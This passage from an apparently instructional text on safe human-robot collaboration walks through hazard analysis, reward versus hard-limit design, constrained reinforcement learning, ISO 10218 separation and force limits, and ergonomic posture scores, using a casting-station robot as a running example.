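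The specialist has to watch for long enough to see this. If jams occur at random six times in eight hours, a one-hour visit has a 47 per cent chance of including none. Even a full shift may not include a repair that happens once a month, so the specialist also needs maintenance records and interviews to learn about rare events. People follow rules more carefully when a stranger is watching, so the specialist should first get management to agree that nobody will be disciplined for what the study finds, and then explain this to the workers.

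### Asking people what they know

Experienced workers have a lot of tacit knowledge, meaning things they know how to do but do not normally put into words. When asked "How do you clear a jam?", they tend to describe the written procedure. Specialists learn more by asking about a particular incident, using the critical decision method. The interviewer asks the operator to recall the last bad jam, puts the events in order, and then goes back over each decision, asking what the operator noticed first, what they expected to happen, and what a new person would have done.

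One operator says that a badly seated casting scrapes instead of clicking, so she starts leaning in before the jam light comes on. A robot that waits for the light will always react after she has started moving. Another operator tugs gently at each casting to feel whether the gripper is about to let go, while a newcomer holds still and waits. The technician mentions that he resets a sensor through the rear gate without cutting the power, because the job takes only 20 seconds. The specialist should check these accounts against observation, since people are often wrong about why they do things.

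Interviews also show what workers would be sorry to lose. At Welfare and colleagues' plant, contact with other people was among the things workers valued most, and many expected robots to reduce it. More than half talked about losing jobs. Those interviews averaged about eight and a half minutes, long enough to learn what people like and dislike but probably too short to learn how they judge a jam by its sound. In *To Safety and Beyond!*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 66 papers on people who work closely with robots, found that the field relies heavily on measurements, and called for more accounts of what the work is like for individuals.

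Operators at the casting station used to fetch their own castings from the store. They are glad they no longer have to carry them, but they miss the walk and the conversation, which the engineer could not have learned from posture scores or accident records.

### Looking for accidents in which nothing breaks

Many traditional safety analyses identify parts that might fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also identifies possible accidents in which every part works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this signal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

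The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes the people affected won't accept, and then identifies the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss in bad enough conditions and that the designers can do something about. Examples are "the arm moves into a space that a person occupies" and "a casting is unsupported above the floor". "The operator stands near the arm" is not a hazard, because the job requires it.

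Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The supervisor sets the pace, the robot's policy moves the arm, and the operator loads the fixture. Each of them acts on some picture of the situation, and the picture can be wrong. The team then takes every control action and asks how it could be unsafe. For opening the gripper, there are four possibilities:

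- The gripper stays shut although the operator has taken the weight, and the operator wrenches at it.
- It opens although the operator has no hold on the casting.
- It opens at the wrong moment, such as when the operator has one hand on the casting and is still reaching with the other.
- It stops opening too soon and leaves the casting half released.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the operator leans in and lifts out a jammed casting. The sensor correctly detects that the fixture is empty. The policy has learned that an empty fixture means a casting is due, so even though nothing has failed, the arm swings the next one towards her while she is bent over the fixture with her hands full. The same jam could injure the technician. He enters from behind, sees that the arm is still and assumes that somebody has switched it off, when it is only waiting for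 the fixture. When the operator clears the jam, the arm moves. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar mistake in ordinary maintenance, where the person responsible for cutting the power doesn't do so because she believes a colleague already has.

They also report a full analysis at an aircraft factory that was introducing robots and large motorised vehicles to carry aircraft parts. Eight employees and a master's student spent three weeks and about 300 hours on it, mostly in one-to-one meetings. The vehicles relied on scanners to avoid hitting people. Workers elsewhere in the company had bypassed such scanners when faults kept them from finishing their work. If someone did the same at this factory, the next driver might not know the scanners were off. The team recommended a warning light or sound whenever the scanners were disabled, and motors that would detect resistance and stop. Leveson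 and Thomas do not say whether the company made these changes.

According to the handbook, in every comparison STPA has found everything that older methods found and more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent confirmation, because Leveson invented the method and the evidence cited is talks at STPA workshops. STPA also depends on the team's imagination, though software can help. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) describes a computer search through the actions a person could take in a robot cell. The search found 22 sequences of up to ten events that ended in an unsafe state. In one sequence of individually unremarkable actions, the person starts the robot with its safety stop overridden, walks off to fetch a part, and comes back to put it on the table while the robot is running.

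### Turning findings into requirements

MammoBot, a robot under development at the University of York, shows how such a study can change a design. Its two arms support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot support these patients themselves because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and people with experience of limited mobility. They then used STPA to look for mistakes that radiographers and patients might make. They also asked, for each step, what would happen if the robot omitted it, did it unprompted, did it too early or too late, or used a wrong value.

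The team revised all 19 of its existing requirements and added eight. One had required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. Now the robot must first confirm that the patient is ready and correctly positioned, and the one-second limit applies only after that. If an engineer had turned the original requirement into a reward, the robot would have earned points for promptly obeying a command given before the patient was ready. A new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

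Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading what the robot was doing. Training would not solve this for patients, who would encounter the robot about once every three years. So far the study has changed a specification but no robot in clinical use, and the team has tried its prototype on a weighted mannequin and one of its own researchers. One revised requirement says the patient must be stable for a "minimum dwell time" before the arms give support, but nobody has yet determined how long that should be.

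The casting team can set out its own findings in the same spirit, with one row for each:

| Finding | What the robot must sense | What the finding demands | Owner | How the team will check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator leans in to clear a jam | A person over the fixture, as well as whether it is empty | Arm stays back until the operator is upright; restart takes seconds | Controls engineer | Stage jams at different points in the cycle, with a dummy before a person |
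| Technician enters from behind | Rear gate open | No movement until the technician has left and reset the cell from outside | Maintenance manager | Open the gate at every stage of the cycle |
| Newcomers wait for the gripper; experienced operators tug | Pull on the casting, and how much weight the operator has taken | Gripper opens promptly, but only when the operator has the weight | Human factors specialist | Count drops and delays among new and experienced operators |
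| Operators hear a bad fit before the light shows | Sound or clamp position | Arm pauses at the first sign of a jam | Robot learning engineer | Compare the arm's pauses with operators' reactions on video |
| Colleagues stop beside the operator to talk | A second person within reach | Arm slows and keeps to the other side | Controls engineer | Walk-past trials from each direction |
| Supervisor raises the pace after a breakdown | Castings per hour | More than 60 an hour needs a new lifting calculation | Product owner | Review the cell's log every month |
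| Operators miss the walk to the store | Nothing | Operators rotate between the station and deliveries | Supervisor | Interview operators after a month |

The second column matters most to the engineer. If the robot gets the same sensor readings whether or not the operator is bent over the fixture, its policy cannot treat the two situations differently, however large the penalty for hitting someone. The team has to add a sensor before the reward can help. The demand in the last row calls for a change to the rota rather than a sensor or a reward. The team must decide separately which of the other demands should become hard limits and which should become terms in the reward.

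Each row has one owner, but the product owner remains responsible for the whole reward. *The use of AI in AV human-factors research and human-factors requirements* (Berger, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warns that when responsibility for a requirement is unclear, people assume someone else is dealing with it. The rear gate is likely to be neglected in this way, because the engineer may consider it a maintenance matter while the maintenance manager considers it part of the robot.

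### When the robot changes the work

The main objection to having a specialist study the work first is that the robot's learned policy then changes the work. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out that safety assessment traditionally assumes a finished machine and conditions that experts can predict, and that neither assumption holds for a robot that learns on the job. They cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person, but ended up moving its hand quite differently because its grip was different. A safe demonstration therefore does not guarantee a safe learned movement, and the assessment may have to be repeated for what the robot has learned.

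The usual advice is to repeat the hazard analysis after every major retraining. Leveson and Thomas say that planned changes must go through a hazard analysis. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA, a hazard analysis method, for this purpose. Because engineers cannot read a neural network's decision logic, they divide the task into phases and test the trained policy in each one under worsening conditions, such as delayed signals or a sensor with up to half its view blocked. They use the hazards they find to change the reward or the training, or to restrict where the robot may operate. Then they retrain the policy and test it again until it meets the safety criteria.

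For the casting robot, the phases might be approach, presentation, release and return, and one test might block part of the camera's view with the operator's shoulder. But Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated their method on a model of a delivery drone in a forest, with nobody working beside it. They acknowledge that people still have to interpret the results and that the method can't guarantee safety.

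Spending 300 hours on analysis after each training run would be impractical. Instead, the team could run the old and new policies through the same situations and compare what the operator would see or feel. If there is a noticeable difference, the team counts the retraining as major and revisits the rows of the table that depend on what changed.

Such a comparison would catch changes in the robot but not in the people. After a few weeks, an operator may notice that the retrained arm arrives two seconds sooner and start reaching for the next casting before the clamp has closed on the last one. The specialist would have to watch the station again once the operators had adjusted to the faster arm.

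## Deciding what is a hard limit and what is a reward term

Once the casting team has its list of demands, it has to decide which ones the robot must never break and which it may trade against output. It is easiest for an engineer to put everything into the reward, adding points for castings and subtracting them for anything bad. But then enough extra castings can outweigh an injury, often without anyone noticing that the reward allows this.

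### The price of an injury

Suppose training produces two policies. The careful one delivers 60 castings an hour and makes a harmful contact with the operator once in 100,000 hours. The fast one delivers 70 an hour and makes a harmful contact once in 1,000 hours. (These figures are invented.) The reward gives 1 point for each casting and subtracts a penalty, P, for each harmful contact, so the average scores per hour are:

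Careful policy: 60 − P/100,000

Fast policy: 70 − P/1,000

The fast policy gains 10 castings an hour and adds 0.00099 contacts an hour, so it scores higher unless P is more than 10/0.00099, or about 10,100 castings. With a penalty of 5,000, which an engineer might think is large compared with one point per casting, the fast policy would score 65 and the careful one 59.95, so the algorithm would choose the fast one. At the careful pace, 10,100 castings take 21 shifts, or about a month. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides whether a crushed hand matters more than a month's production, probably without thinking of it that way.

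A penalty that is large enough to protect the operator today may be too small next year. If a better gripper lets the fast policy deliver 90 castings an hour, the break-even penalty rises to about 30,300, and a penalty of 20,000 is no longer enough.

Rare injuries are a further problem, because the algorithm learns only from what happens in training. In 1,000 hours of simulated work, there is a 37 per cent chance that the fast policy causes no harmful contact. The algorithm would then learn that speed carries no penalty, however large the penalty for harmful contact.

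Putting a price on harm can be defensible. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every outcome of a journey in money, and point out that government agencies already do something similar. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million when it weighed safety measures against their cost. Other people can also challenge a price that is stated explicitly. But the factory gains the extra castings while the operator suffers the injury, and a learning algorithm searches for any behaviour in which the reward for castings outweighs the penalty for injury. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that ruling out a behaviour requires a hard constraint, because a reward can only discourage it.

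### How badly people set the price

Knox and colleagues made much the same calculation for published rewards. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of these, they could compare a journey that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked, and in seven the crash scored higher. This is an easy mistake to make. If a reward adds 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 5 for a crash, a car that crashes after 10 kilometres scores 5 points, and a parked car scores none.

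They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured leaving it parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have favoured driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so its tolerance of crashes is excusable. The others came from research projects, so they do not show what car companies use.

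One argument for a low penalty is that a clumsy car that loses heavily for every crash at the start of training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, so that the final policy is learned under the penalty the designers intended.

Engineers also write rewards that fail at much simpler tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a simulated creature on a small grid. The creature had to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty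 or not.

Of the 30 participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy did not complete the task in every layout. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and the other two states lay in between. The resulting reward gave 0.3 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for ever.

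Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the states in this way, although the algorithm adds rewards up over time. A casting engineer could make the same mistake by giving the arm a point for every second it is safely clear of the operator. The arm could then earn points without ever delivering anything.

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess had overfitted their reward. These participants had tried and rejected a reward that worked much better with a different learning algorithm. The study covered one toy task, and all but one of the participants were students. But the task had a known right answer and nobody could get hurt, so a reward for a factory robot is likely to be harder to write.

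### Robots that finish the job unsafely

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train many of these models to copy demonstrations, so there may be no injury penalty to get wrong. However, developers usually judge the models only by whether they complete the task.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, re-scored 24 such policies on two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on a tabletop and one in a kitchen. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot broke any condition that applied to the task, for example by pressing on something with more than 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kg), pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Fifteen tabletop policies completed over 90 per cent of their tasks, but 18 to 28 per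 cent of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs broke a condition. The kitchen policy with the most successes, at 82 per cent, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

The percentages depend on where Fan and colleagues set the thresholds, although moderate changes to them had little effect on how the policies ranked. Some tasks may be impossible to complete without breaking a condition. Every policy that moved an object from a drawer to the counter broke at least one. The simulations included no people, so the results are not direct evidence about injuries. In a small trial with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

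Training can reduce the problem. Fan and colleagues further trained one tabletop policy on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, so that it learned to favour the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85 to 91 per cent on average, while task success fell by less than one percentage point. After this training, about one run in eleven was still unsafe.

Some hazards can't be detected by measuring force or distance. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need the same movement but differ in meaning, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a hob. Four models were trained only on the harmless versions. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. Limiting the arm's speed would not have helped, because the same movement was safe in the harmless version.

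### Limiting the average

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a team set a tolerable rate of harm instead of a price. Alongside the reward, the engineer defines a cost, such as 1 for each harmful contact and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then looks for the policy that will:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The number d is the bound. A common way to solve this problem is to subtract λ × cost from the reward, where λ, called the multiplier, is a price that the algorithm adjusts for itself. After each round of training, it measures the cost and updates the price:

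λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The penalty weight goes up when the robot causes more harm than the bound allows and comes down when it causes less, though never below zero. The number η sets how large each adjustment is.

Suppose the casting team tolerates one harmful contact in 50,000 hours, so d is 0.00002 an hour. If λ starts at 0 and η is 1,000,000, each round with the fast policy adds 980 to λ. After 11 rounds λ is 10,780, which is above the break-even point of about 10,100, so the careful policy replaces the fast one. The careful policy causes less harm than the bound allows, so each round with it subtracts 10 from λ. After 68 more rounds, λ is low enough for the fast policy to return for one round.

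In the long run, the fast policy runs for about one round in 99. This is also the best solution if the robot may switch between the two policies. The careful policy causes fewer injuries than the limit permits, and the algorithm uses the difference to gain speed.

The average stays within the bound, but an operator who works beside the fast policy faces 50 times the tolerated risk during that hour. The harm could also fall mostly on one group. If newcomers work a tenth of the hours and suffer all the contacts, their risk is ten times the average. A human factors specialist could ask for a separate bound for newcomers or for each phase of the handover, but a bound on an average would still permit individual violations.

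Engineers have applied constrained reinforcement learning to robot foundation models. Fan and colleagues describe SafeVLA, a 2025 project that used it to fine-tune a vision-language-action model while constraining the model's total safety violations. The method suits harms that people can tolerate at a low rate, such as scuffed castings, but preventing a crushed hand requires a safeguard that acts before each movement.

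### Overriding an unsafe action

A run-time filter checks every action just before the robot carries it out, and changes any action that would break a limit. The reward the policy expects makes no difference. Gu and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Suppose the policy calls for the arm to move towards the operator at 1 metre a second, but the operator is so close that the arm could stop in time only from half that speed:

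- Action masking removes the unsafe speeds from the policy's options before it chooses.
- Action replacement discards the choice and substitutes an action known to be safe, such as stopping.
- Action projection picks the closest safe action, which here is the same path at 0.5 metres a second.

Projection usually costs the least output, but a slowed arm can be harder for an operator to read than a stopped one.

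The filter has to act on predictions. In the tabletop tests by Fan and colleagues, excess force typically lasted a single control step and came with little warning, so a filter that waited for the force sensor would act after the impact. The filter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest distance between the robot and the person while the robot brakes, assuming that the person's acceleration stays constant. It then requires the control barrier function, a number based on this distance, to stay on the safe side of zero. People's acceleration varies, so a safety margin has to absorb the prediction error.

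A filter depends on its sensors and its model of the robot. Gu and colleagues mention a method that guarantees safety during learning only if the engineer has an accurate model of the robot or a controller that follows commands perfectly. The filter also cannot protect an operator hidden from the cameras behind the fixture. The team should train the policy with the filter switched on and record how often it intervenes, since a policy that constantly triggers the filter will feel jerky to work beside.

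With the limits in a separate layer, the team can let workers adjust the rest. In *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024), a language model turned a person's spoken or written wishes into a plan, while a separate controller kept the robot within safety limits. The planner multiplied the estimated chance that the plan would work by the estimated chance that the user would like it. A plan with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore scores 0.09, while a plan with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25. Adding the chances would rate the two plans equal. Of 18 participants, 94 per cent preferred this system to an earlier one, but a study this small cannot show how often the safety layer would fail.

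### The distance a robot must keep

ISO 10218, the international standard for robot safety, is the main source of numbers for industrial limits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition of Part 2, which covers complete robot workstations, in February 2025. The new edition includes most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots that share a workspace. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely share a workspace with a robot depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that is harmless when it carries a foam block may be dangerous when it carries a sharp-edged casting.

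The standard covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as also new in the first part, which is for robot manufacturers. A specialist who has watched the station can easily foresee an operator leaning in to free a jam. The standard does not cover medical robots or robots that serve the public, so a hospital cannot rely on it.

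One of its two relevant methods is speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stay far enough away to stop before a person could reach it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the distance:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person moves at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time, T_r, and stopping time, T_s. The robot moves at speed v_r until it reacts, then travels S_s while braking. C allows for a body part passing the sensor's detection point before the sensor responds, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

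Suppose the casting arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre a second, and the last three terms add up to 17 cm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the approach speeds that a related standard, ISO 13855, fixes for people: 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching arm. With the walking speed and steady braking, the distances are:

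| Arm's speed | Person covers | Arm covers | Margins | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 64 cm | 25 cm | 17 cm | 106 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 40 cm | 9 cm | 17 cm | 66 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 28 cm | 3 cm | 17 cm | 48 cm |

Most of the distance allows for the person's movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed human speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 metres a second because its workspace was small, which gives about 35 cm for its slow arm. At the reaching speed of 2.0 metres a second, the same formula gives 63 cm. Someone who has measured how fast people reach at that bench should choose the speed.

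Using the formula also requires knowing how long the robot takes to stop. For a humanoid, this depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety* uses the longest stopping time from its tests and does not treat the resulting distance as certified.

At the casting station, the operator stands beside the fixture and takes each casting from about 30 cm away, so the arm cannot deliver it while staying 48 cm away. The arm could hold still while the operator takes the casting, but it would first have to move closer than 48 cm. The team can have the arm leave castings on a shelf, or use the standard's other method for the last part of the movement.

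### How hard a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting allows contact but caps its force and pressure. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition did not change these limits. The limits appear in an annex that gives guidance, while the annex on separation distance is mandatory.

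To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for skin and muscle. The energy it can absorb before the force reaches the limit, F, is F²/2k, where k is its stiffness. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Here m_R is the moving mass of the robot and m_H is the mass of the body part. With invented values of 200 newtons for a brief knock, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, 8 kg for the arm with its casting, and 2 kg for the operator's hand and forearm, the permitted speed is 0.71 metres per second.

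If the hand is trapped against the fixture, it cannot recoil, so μ rises from 1.6 kg to the robot's full 8 kg. The limit for sustained pressure is also lower, say 100 newtons. The same formula then gives 0.16 metres a second as a rough guide. Moving the handover point away from the fixture could therefore allow a much faster arm. A sharp edge on the casting could require a slower one, because it concentrates the force and reaches the pressure limit sooner.

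The limits describe when healthy adults begin to feel pain, but a worker with an injured wrist may feel it earlier. No limit on the robot can prevent every injury. Zanella and colleagues, for example, ask what a stationary robot could do if somebody ran into it.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows that both methods cap the arm's speed. A run-time filter can therefore enforce either one. The casting team could base the cap on distance when the arm is far from the operator and on contact force when it is near.

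### When there are too many limits

Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot could satisfy the standards by staying switched off. Too many limits can have nearly the same effect, because each one removes some actions and together they may leave none that gets the job done. Suppose the gripper must not open until the operator has the casting's weight, must not hold a casting for more than five seconds, and must not retreat while a hand is near. If the operator turns to answer a colleague with one hand still on the casting, every option breaks a rule, a problem engineers call freezing.

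Frequent stops are a more common drawback. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) notes that a fixed stop zone around a large robot causes many unnecessary stops. The system it describes instead used a protective sphere around each link of the arm, and the spheres grew as the arm sped up and shrank as it slowed. Production still took 11 per cent longer than it would have without interventions. At the casting station, the same slowdown would cut a shift's output from 480 castings to about 432.

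A supervisor who is 48 castings short has a reason to look for a way round the limit, and so do the operators, as the aircraft company's workers did when they bypassed faulty scanners. If someone tapes over a scanner, it no longer protects anyone, so a strict limit can leave people less safe than a moderate one. No experiment has established how many stops workers will tolerate, and the number probably depends on how long each stop lasts. If the arm stops 20 times a shift, the station loses 40 minutes when each restart takes two minutes, but less than two minutes when each takes five seconds.

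This is more a reason to fit the limits to the workplace than to weaken them. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes tracking where people stand and redrawing the zones from a heatmap of their positions. The robot stops when someone is in the inner zone and slows gradually as they approach through the outer one. If the inner zone ends at 1 metre and the outer at 2, the arm moves at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away. The team might find that most stops happen because colleagues walk along a path that crosses the edge of the inner zone, and could then move the path.

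### A rule for sorting requirements

The product owner and the human factors specialist can sort each requirement by asking these questions in order:

1. Can the robot reliably sense the condition, and tell what it means? If not, the team adds a sensor or leaves the decision to a person, who then needs the time and the means to make it.
2. Does the problem arise because people cannot tell what the robot will do, or because a control is slow or awkward? If so, change the interface or the workstation first.
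3. Could a single breach cause serious harm that no amount of output would justify? If so, make it a hard limit, but check that the robot always has a safe action left. Anything the law demands, such as a duty under EU machinery law, is also a limit.
4. Would the people affected accept slightly more of it in exchange for something else? If so, make it a reward term.

Many requirements need splitting before they fit. "The gripper opens promptly, but only when the operator has the weight" contains a limit and a reward term:

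| Requirement at the casting station | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arm stays back while the operator leans over the fixture | Hard limit | One blow could injure, and the arm can always wait |
| No movement while the rear gate is open | Hard limit, wired into the cell | It must hold whatever the policy has learned |
| Gripper opens only when the operator has the weight | Hard limit | A dropped casting can break a foot |
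| Gripper then opens promptly | Reward term | A short delay is a nuisance |
| Arm pauses at the first sound of a bad fit | Reward term | False alarms cost output, and the first limit already protects the operator |
| Casting arrives at a comfortable height | Reward term, within the lifting limit | Small differences in posture matter by degrees |
| Restart after a jam takes seconds | Interface change | A slow restart tempts operators to reach in |
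| Freeing a jammed casting | Left to the operator | It takes touch and judgement that the robot lacks |

The team will probably miss some limits that experienced workers follow without mentioning. Scobee developed a way to infer likely limits from demonstrations by looking for actions that the reward would favour but people never take. Operators who never reach behind the fixture may be avoiding a place that traps fingers, or they may have nothing to fetch there, so the specialist should ask them before the engineer turns the pattern into a limit.

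## Turning posture and physical strain into a reward

The casting team has decided to reward comfortable handovers that stay within the lifting limit, so the learning algorithm needs a comfort score for every handover. Ergonomists have two widely used methods for scoring posture, but they designed both for a person filling in a worksheet.

### Scoring a posture by hand

Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA) focuses on the arms, neck and trunk. *Aligning Computer Vision with Expert Assessment* explains that the ergonomist rates two groups of body parts and combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 7, which corresponds to one of four action levels. A score of 1 or 2 is acceptable, and a 7 means the work should change immediately. Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA) covers the legs more fully and runs from 1 to 15, with five risk levels. In *An Overview of REBA Method Applications in the World*,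 Hita-Gutiérrez, Gómez-Galán and colleagues (2020) trace REBA to a team of ergonomists, physiotherapists and nurses who analysed about 600 working postures.

Both tools sort joint angles into bands. In REBA, an upright trunk gets 1 point, a forward bend of up to 20 degrees gets 2, a bend of 20 to 60 degrees gets 3, and anything beyond that gets 4. Twisting adds a point. The ergonomist looks up the combined score for the trunk, neck and legs in one table and for the arms and wrists in another. They add points for heavy loads and awkward grips, then combine the two results in a third table. Finally, they add points for activity, such as repeating a movement more than four times a minute.

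Suppose the robot offers castings 150 cm above the floor and 60 cm in front of the operator's ankles. The team lowers the handover to 100 cm and brings it in to 30 cm. For an operator whose shoulders are 145 cm high, the scores are roughly:

| | Handover at 150 cm | Handover at 100 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | Slight forward lean: 2 | Slight forward lean: 2 |
| Neck and legs | 1 each | 1 each |
| Upper arms | Raised 75 degrees: 3 | Hanging down: 1 |
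| Elbows | Bent 40 degrees: 2 | Bent 65 degrees: 1 |
| Wrists | Straight: 1 | Straight: 1 |
| First table (trunk, neck, legs) | 2 | 2 |
| Second table (arms, wrists), plus 1 for a fair grip | 5 | 2 |
| REBA score | 4 (medium risk) | 2 (low risk) |

The casting's weight adds nothing, because REBA gives points only for loads of 5 kg or more.

### The trouble with bands

Suppose that another handover position makes the operator bend forward 25 degrees. If the robot moves the casting so that she bends only 21 degrees, her trunk still gets 3 points, but at 19 degrees it gets 2. Many optimisation methods rely on the gradient, which is how steeply a score changes as each joint moves. Because this score changes in steps, its gradient is zero within each step and undefined at the edges, so these methods can't use it to find which way to adjust her posture.

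Reinforcement learning algorithms try actions and compare the resulting rewards, so they do not need the reward's gradient. But if 25 and 21 degrees earn the same reward, comparing them does not show which is better, and the algorithm has to find by chance the angle at which the reward changes.

In *Ergonomic Optimization in Worker-Robot Bimanual Object Handover*, Amani and Akhavian (2024) show how rare good handover positions can be. They put a simulated construction worker in front of a box and divided the space within reach into about 3.4 million handover positions. Only 0.004 per cent of these, or about 136, gave the best posture score. REBA's third table added to the problem by hiding real changes in posture. When people had to twist to reach a box on one side, the result from the first table rose from 2 to 3, but the final REBA score stayed at 4.

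They therefore rewarded the algorithm for a finer score, E, taken before the final table. The reward was 1/E², plus a term that favoured holding the box symmetrically. Lowering E from 5 to 4 raises the first term from 0.04 to about 0.06. Scoring every position took around three hours, while the algorithm found the best score within a two-minute limit. Five people from the laboratory then wore a headset and reached for a virtual box, and their REBA scores were lower at the learned position than at the nearest reachable one. The box weighed nothing and the simulated body did not match each person's, so this is evidence about posture in an easy case.

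### Replacing the tables with a smooth score

Engineers had already tried smooth substitutes, such as adding up the squared distance of each joint from a neutral position. In *DULA*, Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2021) objected that these differ too much from the scores ergonomists have validated. They instead trained a neural network to imitate RULA and called it the Differentiable Upper Limb Assessment (DULA), where "differentiable" means that it has a gradient. *DULA and DEBA* (Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues, 2022) added DEBA, a whole-body version that imitates REBA.

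For each of the two networks, DULA and DEBA, the researchers generated 6 million postures by computer and scored them with a script that several ergonomists had checked. Very good and very bad postures are rare among random ones, so the researchers generated extra examples near a neutral posture. The networks take joint angles and facts about the task, such as the load, and return a continuous score, such as 3.4 instead of 3. After rounding, DULA matched RULA on 99.73 per cent of the postures held back for testing, and DEBA matched REBA on 99.16 per cent.

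These figures measure how well the networks copy the worksheets, not how well the worksheets predict injury. Accuracy also conflicts somewhat with usefulness. The worksheet scores change in steps, and a network that copied them perfectly would be just as flat between steps, so the gradient helps only where the network smooths the steps.

To find a better posture, the computer looks for the joint angles q that will:

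minimise DULA(q), with the hand staying where the task needs it and every joint within its normal range

The gradient shows which joints affect the score most. In one example, small changes at the trunk and wrist would lower the score more than changes anywhere else. Each round of the search took about 0.19 seconds. A search that used RULA directly and tried 10,000 postures in each round took about 162 seconds, which is far too slow for a robot to respond to a moving person, although it found target postures with slightly lower scores.

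Yazdani and colleagues compared their smooth scores with the original scores on recordings of four students lifting, pulling, pushing and reaching, and the smooth scores followed the originals closely. They tested the posture corrections only in simulation, where a virtual operator of a remote-controlled robot was programmed to accept much of the advice. The operator's risk score fell, but the tasks took longer.

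More recent work builds smooth scores without copying the tables. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, measure how far each joint is from a comfortable angle, multiply by a weight for that joint, and combine the results as a single distance:

cost = √(Σ (weight × distance from the comfortable angle)²)

If the elbow has a weight of 2 and one shoulder angle has a weight of 1, errors of 0.2 radians at the elbow and 0.5 at the shoulder give a cost of √(0.4² + 0.5²), or 0.64. The cost falls steadily as either error shrinks. In the main experiment, a robot held a workpiece and guided three people into position to drill it, over 27 trials. The average cost was 3, 7 and 10 per cent lower for the three people than with the shortest path. Most of the monitored muscles also worked less hard, which is more informative because the planner was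 built to reduce the cost but did not use muscle activity.

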